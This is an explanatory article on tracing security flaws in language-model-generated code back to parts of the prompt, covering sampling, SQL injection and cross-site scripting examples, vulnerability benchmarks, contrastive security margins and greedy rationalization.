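# Tracing insecure code written by language models back to the prompt

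## How a language model comes to write insecure code, and what attribution asks

Large language models can write working software from a short request, and much of that software has security flaws. Prompt attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a model's input led to a given piece of output. For insecure code, this means finding the words of the request, the lines of surrounding code or the comments that led the model to write a particular flaw. A developer would then know what to change in the prompt, and a researcher would know a little more about why the flaw appears.

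### From prompt to program

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The prompt is everything the model receives before it writes. In a chat, the prompt may be a single sentence. In a coding agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands, the prompt also includes the files the agent has opened so far.

From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the program, the probability of the whole program is

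P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written, so an early choice can largely determine later ones. For example, once a line of Python begins with a string that has a slot for a variable, the most likely continuation fills the slot with one.

Current models often write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and later tokens depend on that text too. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six open-weight reasoning models and found that between 52.4% and 99.8% of the lines in the delivered code had already appeared word for word in a draft inside the reasoning. A flaw in the final program may therefore be copied from the draft, in which case the prompt had its effect earlier, when the model wrote that draft.

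A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains, so less probable tokens come up more often and the same prompt can yield different programs. Suppose the model gives an unsafe continuation a probability of 0.6 and a safe one 0.4. At temperature 1 about six programs in ten will have the flaw, and at temperature 0 all of them will. A low temperature therefore makes the output repeatable but not necessarily safe.

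This procedure does not check for security. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such a model produces the completion most likely to follow the existing code, which may not be the best code by any other measure.

### Two flaws in a few lines of Python

Security engineers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that the American non-profit MITRE has published since 2006. The current edition, *CWE List Version 5.0*, has 956 entries. An entry describes a weakness, a type of mistake that recurs across products. A vulnerability is a security problem in a specific product, and MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* presents the weakness as what allowed it to happen.

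Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89) hold the top two places in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and an injection flaw looks like this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function pastes whatever the visitor typed into the database command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. The secure version passes the value separately from the command: `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`.

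Cross-site scripting has the same shape, with a web page in place of the database:

```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return f"<h1>Hello, {name}</h1>"
```

An attacker can send someone a link in which the "name" is a piece of JavaScript, and the victim's browser runs it as if it came from the site. Python web frameworks supply an escaping function, and writing `escape(name)` inside the braces turns the script into harmless text.

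Both functions behave correctly in a quick trial with an ordinary name, which is why a developer who checks only that the code works will miss the problem. (A customer called O'Brien would expose the first one by crashing it.)

A CWE number identifies a type of flaw but not its location in the code, and one mistake can fit several numbers. Pearce and colleagues describe a C program that takes the number of items in a shopping list as input and reserves memory for that many without checking the value. This mistake fits CWE-20, improper input validation, and at least two more specific entries. Tracing a flaw to the prompt therefore also requires identifying the tokens involved.

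### How researchers detect a flaw

A static analyser searches source code, without running it, for patterns that experts have described. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, expresses these patterns as queries. Its query for SQL injection looks for a path that lets outside input reach a database command without being made safe. Pearce and colleagues ran CodeQL's Python suite, which checks 153 properties, on login code that Copilot had completed. It flagged the lines that built the SQL query as CWE-89, the category for SQL injection.

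An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used tests that send injection strings to a web application and check for leaked records. For path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted directory, the tests sent the same malicious paths in several encodings. An attack counted as successful only if the application read a planted marker file or wrote the attacker's content outside the permitted directory.

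A successful attack proves that the flaw is there, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, since another input might have worked. One flaw can also hide another. In one of Sun and colleagues' applications, the test for badly protected credentials did not trigger because a missing authorisation check had already exposed the same data.

Static analysis raises false alarms and misses real flaws. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation, that a static verdict reflects the checker, and that only an executed attack tests the code itself. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report that CodeQL flagged none of 90 programs for which a mathematical solver had found a concrete input that triggers the flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the rival analyser that selected those programs. Most of the 90 are C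 programs, typically with an unchecked multiplication in a request for memory, so the result is weak evidence of how well CodeQL detects SQL injection.

Security tests also need checking. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, reviewed an existing collection and found security tests that inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. They rewrote the tests and added a control in which the vulnerable code, with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments, must still fail.

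Detector errors affect attribution, because attribution starts from an output that a detector has flagged as vulnerable. If the flag is a false positive, attribution will explain code that is actually harmless.

### How often current models write flaws

The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that a stated test or analyser finds vulnerable. It is best calculated only over programs that work, since a program that does nothing can't be attacked.

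Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six frontier agents, with specifications that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, and 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and withstood the attacks, with Claude Fable 5 achieving the highest share. The table puts these results on the same scale as those of two other groups. The figures for Wu and colleagues and for Patir and colleagues are calculated from their published rates.

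| Benchmark | Models | Working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|
| LSCBench (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72–76% |
| SecCodeBench (Han and colleagues) | six open-weight reasoning models | 42.6–61.3% |
| BaxBench (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 35.0% |
| CWEval (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 28.7% |
| CWEval (Han and colleagues) | the same six open-weight models | 13.2–35.6% |

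Han and colleagues ran the same six models on two benchmarks, and the worst model on CWEval did better than the best one on SecCodeBench. The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of model. Results also vary by task within a benchmark. On LSCBench, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure, compared with 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold information that the specification did not describe as sensitive.

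These benchmarks also consist of tasks where a flaw is likely, and flaws are less likely in ordinary code. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files on GitHub that developers had attributed to AI tools and found a detectable CWE in 12.1% of them. The figure people still quote most, roughly 40%, is outdated. Pearce and colleagues obtained it in 2021 from 1,689 programs that a preview version of Copilot wrote for 89 deliberately risky scenarios.

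### Prompt, habit and chance

The model may have written the unsafe query in `find_user` because another file in the prompt builds its queries that way, or because the training data held many such queries. It may also have given the safe version a higher probability, but random sampling picked the unsafe one.

The prompt affects how secure a model's code is. Sun and colleagues gave agents pairs of identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a secure implementation 91.0% of the time when that code was secure and 42.0% of the time when it was insecure. The wording of the request also matters. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%.

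Habit is harder to trace, because researchers can seldom inspect the training data. *GoodVibe* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to write safer code, attributes insecure defaults to the large amount of insecure and incomplete code in models' training data. This is plausible, and Wu and colleagues have more direct evidence for it. Their security experts read 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model.

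A model's habit of writing insecure code does not necessarily mean it lacks knowledge of security. Patir and colleagues tested four systems on thousands of fixed-answer questions about secure coding rules, and the lowest average score on any of the three rule catalogues was 86.2%. Some of the same systems wrote exploitable code at high rates. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review flawed programs that the models themselves had written, and the models identified the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. The security knowledge these models gained in training did not reliably carry over from answering questions to writing code.

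Because a model samples its output, the same prompt can produce a flaw in one program and not in another. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code by models and by people, takes three solutions per task to test whether a flaw is a stable property of a model or an accident of one sample. At temperature 0, this variation nearly disappears. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, generated three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and task. The test verdicts differed in only two combinations, which they attributed to rounding on the graphics processor. At ordinary temperatures, chance can distort a comparison between prompts. Suppose one prompt yields a flaw 30% of the time and another 60% of the time. With a single program from each, the safer prompt looks worse in 12% of trials, and the two look the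 same in 46%.

Repeated sampling can show whether a prompt's effect persists despite randomness in the model's output. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports vulnerability rates for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B at several temperatures. The rates varied with temperature, but poorly specified prompts were still associated with more vulnerabilities.

Prompt, habit and chance act together to produce insecure code, so they shouldn't be treated as shares of blame that add up to 100%. Training sets the model's weights, the weights turn a prompt into probabilities, and sampling turns the probabilities into one program. A bad example in the prompt does harm only because training produced a model that imitates examples. An experimenter can hold two of these factors constant and vary the third. For anyone outside the company that trained the model, the prompt is usually the easiest to vary.

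### What prompt attribution asks

Prompt attribution takes the trained model as given and tries to explain why this prompt made this flaw as probable as it was. The result, called an attribution, is a score for each part of the prompt or a selection of the parts that mattered. If the model would have written the flaw under almost any wording, as seems to happen with some flaws, little in the prompt will explain it. If the flaw was improbable and was sampled by chance, the prompt can explain why it was possible but not why it appeared this time.

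Two related lines of research address different questions from prompt attribution. Training-data attribution looks for the documents in the training set that shaped the model's behaviour. Explanations of vulnerability detectors pick out the parts of finished code that led a program to classify it as safe or unsafe. For `find_user`, training-data attribution might lead to an old database tutorial, and the explanation of a detector would probably highlight the line with the f-string. Prompt attribution might lead to a neighbouring function, forty lines up, that builds its query the same way. Only this last finding gives the developer something to edit before running the model again.

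Danas's undergraduate thesis at William & Mary, *Security and Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2024), appears to be the first work to address the question directly, for SQL injection and cross-site scripting in Python. Very few studies have addressed it directly since. In the closest large experiment, *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) deleted one phrase at a time from 150 requests and counted the flaws in the resulting code. They describe their experiment as the first of its kind.

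## Choose the output to explain and the secure code to compare it with

An attribution method changes or weighs parts of the prompt and records how much a number changes. Because a program is text, the experimenter must first choose a number to represent the flaw. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a function that turns a model's output into such a number a scalarizer. Insecure code has four main candidates, which can give different explanations of the same flaw: the probability of one token, the probability of the vulnerable span (the tokens where the flaw lies), a comparison between that span and secure code, and the share of flawed programs among many samples.

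### A running example

The following example is invented, including its numbers. A developer wants a function that looks up a user, and the model receives this prompt:

```python
def find_order(db, number):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '{number}'").fetchone()

def find_invoice(db, ref):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE ref = '{ref}'").fetchone()

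# Write find_user as a short one-liner.
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(
```

The function `find_order` is part A, `find_invoice` is part B, and the comment asking for a one-liner is part C. The last two lines stay in place throughout. The model continues with `f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")`, which is open to SQL injection. The secure alternative at the same place is `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, where the question mark is a placeholder for the name.

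The security margin is the log-probability of the vulnerable span minus the log-probability of the secure alternative, given the same prompt. At zero the two are equally likely, and above zero the flaw is more likely. Suppose the margin comes out as follows for each combination of parts:

| Parts in the prompt | Security margin | Probability of the f-string |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 27% |
| A, B or both | 1 | 73% |
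| C alone | 0 | 50% |
| C with A, B or both | 2 | 88% |

Either A or B alone raises the margin by 2, and having both raises it no further. C adds 1 in every case. The percentages assume that the model always writes one of these two continuations. The margin M is then the log-odds of the f-string, and the f-string's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−M). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same relation between margin and log-odds for a model's choice between two names.

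### Scoring one token or a whole span

The simplest number is the probability of the token at which the flaw begins:

P(v₁ | x, h)

Here x is the prompt, h is what the model has written before the flaw, and v₁ is the first token of the vulnerable span. An experimenter needs the model's probabilities at only one position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, call the text just before such a decisive token a "CWE risk node". In their example, the node comes before the name of a C function, which could be either `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its size, or `strncpy`, which takes a limit. Two security experts independently marked the nodes in 15% of 1,353 C and C++ functions and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). People can therefore usually find the place where the code could have become vulnerable.

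A single token misleads when it does not settle the matter. In the running example, an `f` before the quotation mark points to the flaw, but a plain quotation mark could open either the secure query or one that joins the name on with a plus sign, which is just as unsafe. The probability of the whole span avoids this:

log P(v | x, h) = log P(v₁ | x, h) + log P(v₂ | x, h, v₁) + … + log P(vₘ | x, h, v₁ … vₘ₋₁)

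Researchers compute it with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the tokens of a fixed text in place of those it would have sampled and recording the probability it assigns to each. The procedure is deterministic and works even with prompts that would almost never lead the model to write that text. The model must return probabilities for text the experimenter supplies, which usually means it must have open weights. With a reasoning model, h includes the reasoning, and if the model copied the flaw from a draft there, it is better to score the draft.

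Teacher forcing can also help to find the span, since a failed exploit test shows that a program is insecure but not which line is responsible. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing model each finished program and measured the probability it assigned to each token of the same program as its reply, once under an instruction to review security and once under an instruction to review style. One program ran a user's input through Python's `eval`. Under the security instruction, the model gave under 1% to the token that actually followed `eval` and 74% to the start of a safer call. Under the style instruction, it gave the actual token 51%. Ranking statements by this difference put the vulnerable one first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. A static analyser had also marked the vulnerable line in these programs, so the result is weaker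 evidence about flaws that leave no visible pattern.

On a smaller sample, GPT-5.6 Sol named the vulnerable lines directly and did better, at 70% against 54%. When statements were ranked by the probability the writing model had given their tokens, lowest first, the flaw came first in only 5% of programs, so the models had mostly given their flawed code high probability.

### Why the number needs a contrast

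The f-string's probability depends on everything that makes it plausible at that point, including the surrounding Python code, the bracket that has just opened, and the function's use of a database. Attributing the f-string in isolation mostly explains why Python appears there at all. The developer wants to know why the model wrote an f-string instead of a placeholder, and anything that raises the probability of both equally is irrelevant to that question.

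Explanations of this form come from philosophy, and Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought them to language models. They ask why a model predicted a target instead of a foil, a specific alternative. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to credit the word just before the prediction, which accounts for the "-ing" ending and little else. With "crying" as the foil the credit goes to "dog", and with "walking" as the foil it goes to "stop". The method attributes the difference

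q(target | x) − q(foil | x)

where q is the model's output for a token.

Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of English sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which word should affect the prediction. For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally identified that word better than ordinary explanations did. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between the word and the prediction, which is encouraging for code, where a model may be imitating a function many lines up. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based one and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Because that gain is small and the experiment used small models and English prose, the stronger reason to use contrastive explanations for code is that we want to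 know why the model wrote insecure code rather than secure code.

For a flaw, the target is the vulnerable span v and the foil is the secure alternative s:

M(x) = log P(v | x, h) − log P(s | x, h)

This is the security margin, and computing it requires teacher forcing on two texts instead of one. Yan and Yao, whose data appear below, use a length-adjusted version to rank attention heads, which are components inside the model.

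The logarithms matter because the same influence can look large or negligible when measured in probabilities. Adding 2 to the margin raises the f-string's probability from 27% to 73% if the margin starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that swap a model's internal activations, recommend computing several metrics and trust the difference in log-probability most when they disagree. The metrics did disagree when *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the subject accounted for much more of the effect when measured by probability than by the log-scale difference.

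A margin can also mislead, because it can rise when the f-string becomes more likely or when the placeholder becomes less likely, so both terms are worth checking separately. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn about interventions that damage the model's predictions. If deleting a line garbles the prompt, the model may spread its probability more evenly over all continuations. This shrinks a large margin, so the deleted line can look like a cause of the flaw even if it only kept the prompt coherent.

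### Choosing the secure alternative

The secure alternative can come from the model or from an editor. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, sampled ten programs per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sorted them with CodeQL, and paired safe programs with vulnerable ones. Where possible, they paired programs from the same prompt, so that a difference in prompts could not explain a difference in code. But only 6% to 9% of those pairs, depending on the weakness, differed by a single focused change. The others involved restructuring or rewriting, so a margin between two such programs also measures differences in layout and variable names.

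To explain one particular flaw, it is usually better to compare the insecure code with a copy that has the smallest edit that removes the flaw, because the two versions then differ only there. The edited line may be in a style the model rarely uses, which would lower the line's log-probability. If the reduction is the same under every prompt, it cancels when the experimenter compares margins between prompts.

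Even then, one string may poorly represent the secure or insecure code the model could write. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 would give "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one. Code has the same problem. Suppose a model gives the f-string 30%, string joining with a plus sign 25%, and the placeholder 40%. The margin between the f-string and the placeholder is −0.29, which suggests that secure code is more likely, although 55% of the output is insecure. Adding the probabilities within each group before taking logarithms gives a margin of log(0.55 / 0.40) = 0.32.

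*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that other wordings can't change which answer is most likely if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Here the f-string and the placeholder are only 10 percentage points apart, and all other strings have a total probability of 30%, so the experimenter has to group the variants.

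Length is a further complication. Each additional token usually lowers the log-probability of a text, and secure programs are often longer because they contain checks and error handling. Length normalisation divides by the number of tokens:

(1/m) × log P(v | x, h)

Researchers often use this averaging to compare answers of different lengths, and Yan and Yao apply it to whole programs. However, the difference between two averages is no longer the log-odds of the two texts and does not convert into a probability. Averaging also makes a difference at one decisive token look small. If the log-probabilities of two 200-token programs differ by 2 at one token and nowhere else, their averages differ by 0.01. For short spans such as those in the running example, the plain margin is easier to interpret.

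### Flaws with a token to explain and flaws without one

All this assumes that the flaw is somewhere in the text, but researchers differ on how local flaws are. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) treats security as a local property and trains models with different objectives for different regions of a program. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives examples of local mistakes, such as using `gets` instead of the safer `fgets`, an encryption key that is too short, or a count that is off by one. But according to *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), a single token is rarely the cause, and the usual causes are missing logic, weak condition checks and improper use of resources. Chen and colleagues mark individual risk nodes but agree that real vulnerabilities are seldom isolated token errors.

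Some flaws are unsafe choices and others are missing checks, and the difference determines what an attribution can target. An unsafe-choice flaw comes from one local choice, such as a weak hash function, so the attribution can target a token or short span. A missing-check flaw comes from leaving something out. In an example from Sternfeld and colleagues, a model writes a Python function to unpack an archive. The secure version checks that every file will land inside the destination folder before calling `extractall`, while the vulnerable version calls it without checking. Because both versions call `extractall`, attributing the probability of that call would explain why the function unpacks an archive but would miss the flaw.

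One possible target is the probability of the missing check at the point where it belongs. Rahman and colleagues observe that under teacher forcing, the omission shows up at the token just after the gap, where a security reviewer would have begun the check. The experimenter can compare the probability of a check's first tokens with that of the token that actually came next. This works if the check has a predictable form and place. A path check could be a helper function, a condition inside a loop or a filter applied earlier, so any one version may have a tiny probability even when the model usually includes some check. The vulnerability rate is then the safer target because it counts all versions together.

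You can't reliably tell the kind of flaw from its CWE number. In Yan and Yao's pairs for unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), where a program turns untrusted data into live objects, 71% of the secure versions replaced a dangerous function. For cross-site scripting, 44% added a guard and 32% made a replacement. Sternfeld and colleagues divide flaws similarly and group SQL injection with input handling, where the fix usually adds a transformation or a guard. But in the running example, the fix replaces an expression at the same place, so the flaw counts as an unsafe choice.

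### Counting flaws over repeated samples

The vulnerability rate needs no probabilities at all. If a detector finds k flawed programs among n samples from prompt x, the estimate is

R(x) = k / n

For many commercial models, this is the only one of the four numbers available. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that reads log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from those two models with reasoning switched off. But switching off reasoning changes the conditions under which the flaw arose, and the values cover only text the model generated, whereas teacher forcing needs them for text the experimenter supplies.

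When only the model's text is available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure how similar each new output is to the original. On summaries and question answering, some of these similarity scores led to explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. Similarity is a poor guide to security, though, so a detector has to score the code instead. Renaming every variable changes much of a program but leaves the injection in place. Replacing the f-string with a placeholder removes the injection by changing a few characters.

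A part of the prompt can also matter a good deal but barely change the rate when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Rahman and colleagues collected 14,495 programs that worked but were insecure, and 86% of them had only insecure siblings, meaning other samples from the same model, task and temperature. With three samples at each temperature, a program had at most two siblings, so a true rate of about 93% could produce that figure. The problem is worse at temperature 0, where the rate can only be 0% or 100%. In the running example, adding A to an empty prompt changes the output from secure to insecure. Adding C next doesn't change the rate, although it raises the margin by 1.

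At ordinary temperatures the main problem is noise. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of samples needed from each prompt is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 40% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 programs per prompt. With only ten programs per prompt, the prompt with the lower true rate shows the higher rate in about a quarter of trials. Large differences take far fewer programs to detect. Telling 50% from 88%, the rates for C alone and for the full prompt in the running example, takes about 20 programs per prompt.

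Sternfeld and colleagues drew ten programs per prompt when they repeated their experiment at temperature 0.8, and compared the counts with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If five of a prompt's ten programs were flawed, a changed prompt would have to produce either no flawed programs or ten before that test found a significant difference at the 5% level. Attribution requires more programs because it tests many parts of a prompt. Removing each of 20 parts in turn, with enough samples to detect a drop in flawed programs from 50% to 40%, would take about 8,000 programs, whereas computing the margin would take 42 teacher-forced scores.

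## Find the smallest set of tokens that reproduces the flaw

After choosing a number to represent the flaw, an experimenter can test how little of the prompt the model needs to write the same thing. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) define a "rationale" as a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the same prediction. In their opening example, GPT-2 reads "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" and predicts "constitutionality". The words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough for that prediction.

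Let yₜ be the token to explain, S a set of positions before it, and y_S the tokens at those positions. The best rationale is then

S* = the smallest S for which argmax_y P(y | y_S) = yₜ

where argmax picks the most probable token. A context of 500 tokens has 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, and the problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. Vafa and colleagues approximate the answer with a procedure they call greedy rationalization.

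### Adding one token at a time

The search builds the rationale from nothing:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining token in turn, and compute the probability of the target each time.
3. Keep the token that gives the highest probability.
4. Stop if the target is now the model's top prediction. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each round therefore computes

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {k*}, where k* is the position k that maximises P(yₜ | tokens at Sₙ ∪ {k})

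In Vafa and colleagues' illustration, the target is "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13 and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so the search keeps "loud". In practice, the search starts with the last token before the target instead of an empty set, because a transformer computes its next prediction at that token.

The procedure needs the model's probabilities but not its internals. It never removes a token, so one chosen early can stay in the rationale even after later choices make it redundant. On 40 test cases where Vafa and colleagues could also search exhaustively, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

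The stopping rule is a bigger limitation for insecure code. Vafa and colleagues note that the search must end because, in the worst case, the rationale grows to the full context. This holds only if the target is the top prediction given the full context. If the model gives the secure code a probability of 0.6 and the flaw 0.4, the software can still sample the flaw, but even the full context doesn't make the flaw the top prediction, so it has no rationale in this sense.

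### Two bad examples, one rationale

The running example has three removable parts: the insecure functions `find_order` (A) and `find_invoice` (B), and the comment asking for a one-liner (C). The search treats each part as a single unit and starts from the two lines that always stay. With only those lines, the f-string has a probability of 27%. Adding C alone raises it to 50%, and adding A or B alone raises it to 73%. A and B tie, so the search takes A, which comes first. The f-string is now the top prediction, so the search returns A alone.

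That answer is correct, since A is sufficient and no smaller set is. But it is a poor guide to repairing the prompt. If the developer deletes A, B and C remain, and the f-string's probability stays at 88%. B was an equally good answer, but the search returned only one of the two. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can have several solutions and ask for only one, which is reasonable for explaining a word in a sentence. Code is more repetitive, and a project that builds one query unsafely may well build many others the same way.

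C, by contrast, doesn't belong to any smallest rationale, because A or B is enough without it. But once the developer has deleted A and B, deleting C too lowers the probability of the f-string from 50% to 27%. A rationale lists what is enough to produce the flaw, whereas a developer usually wants to know what to remove to prevent it.

Removing the first rationale from the prompt and searching again partly solves this. The second search returns B. The third has only C left, which makes the f-string as likely as the placeholder but not more likely, so there is no further rationale. The repeated searches find both bad examples but still miss C.

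An empty rationale is also informative. If the f-string had been the top prediction with only the fixed lines in place, the search would have returned none of the three parts. This would suggest that the flaw came from the model's own tendencies, although A and B could still have made it more likely.

The original method explains one token without comparing it to an alternative, so its first few picks can be tokens that only make Python likely. For a flaw, it makes sense to use the security margin instead, adding whichever token raises the margin most at each step and stopping once the margin is above zero. In the running example, both versions give the same result because the model has only two possible continuations.

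### Why the model needs extra training

The search asks the model for predictions from scattered tokens with gaps between them, and ordinary training doesn't include such text. In principle, the probability given an incomplete context is an average over everything that could have filled the gap. If the second of three tokens is missing,

P(y₃ | y₁) = Σ_k P(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) × P(y₂ = k | y₁)

With hundreds of missing tokens, this sum is far too large to compute. Giving the model only the remaining tokens is easy, but its training doesn't make the result close to the sum. For example, Vafa and colleagues show that when GPT-2 receives only the token "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the".

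They solve this by fine-tuning the model on text with tokens missing. Half the time the model gets the full context. Otherwise, they pick a size at random and then a random subset of that size. They pick the size first because the search needs contexts of just a few tokens, and nearly all subsets of a long text contain about half its tokens. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, 99% of subsets have between 464 and 560. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, took 15 hours on one graphics processor and didn't worsen its predictions on complete text.

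The extra training makes the rationales shorter and more likely to leave out irrelevant text. Vafa and colleagues wrote short passages in which an early word, such as "Japan", determines the last word, such as "Tokyo", with an irrelevant sentence in between. Greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens on the original GPT-2 and 7.1 on the fine-tuned one. The share that included nothing from the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%.

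The other methods in the test all ranked tokens by gradients or attention weights, and none scored above 13%, compared with that 43%. Still, more than half of the greedy rationales contained at least one token from a sentence that had no bearing on the answer. If a rationale for an SQL injection flaw includes a stray bracket or a word from an unrelated comment, its inclusion is weak evidence that the token mattered.

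### The explained model and the deployed one

One objection to fine-tuning is that the experimenter ends up explaining a different model from the one that wrote the flaw. Equal accuracy on complete text doesn't answer this objection, because two models can predict code equally well while relying on different parts of it.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) recommends training the model to handle incomplete inputs, even though the result is a different model. An ordinary model's response to such inputs depends partly on accidents, such as its random starting weights, and people don't expect an explanation to reflect those. On six text-classification datasets, the extra training reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The experimenter therefore has to choose between an explanation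 of the original model that contains artefacts and a cleaner explanation of a similar model.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the choice by masking words while they fine-tune a model for its task, so the model they explain is the one they would deploy. They also test statistically whether masked inputs still look normal to the model, which they point out Vafa and colleagues had not done. This method suits anyone who trains their own classifier, but it doesn't help a developer who got an insecure function from a commercial coding model and can't retrain it.

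For code, removing whole units, such as functions, avoids much of the problem. The deployed model should handle a prompt without `find_order` normally because it is still an ordinary Python file, unlike a prompt reduced to `def`, a quotation mark and half a table name. This gives a coarser answer, but the developer often needs nothing more precise than the name of a function.

Another way to keep the deployed model is to start from the full prompt and cut it down. Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that makes a program fail, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies it to prompts. The procedure splits the prompt into segments and removes a segment only if the model's output stays equivalent. When it can't remove any large segment, it tries smaller ones, and it ends when removing any single remaining piece would stop the output from being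 equivalent. It needs no probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text.

Alfageeh and colleagues ran this procedure on six unmodified open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. They used it to shrink a 1,749-character worked example showing how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. On average, the models needed only about a third of the text. But at temperature 0, the procedure removed 87.3% of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B and 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B, so the necessary part of a prompt depends heavily on the model.

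The experiment did not involve security, but a security test could replace the equivalence check. Ties would still be a problem, because on the running example this procedure also ends with either A or B, depending on how it splits the prompt. The remaining text can also be as fragmentary as a token-level rationale, so the concern about unnatural inputs still applies. The result does at least describe how the deployed model responds to that text.

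### Rationales for two security flaws

Danas applied greedy rationalization to Python samples with cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89), using a GPT-2 model. Danas then grouped the rationale tokens by their role in the code's structure to find patterns in single samples and across the collection. The two weaknesses had different patterns. Danas concludes in the thesis that each weakness arises from different aspects of the code context, and that prevention must target the particular weakness.

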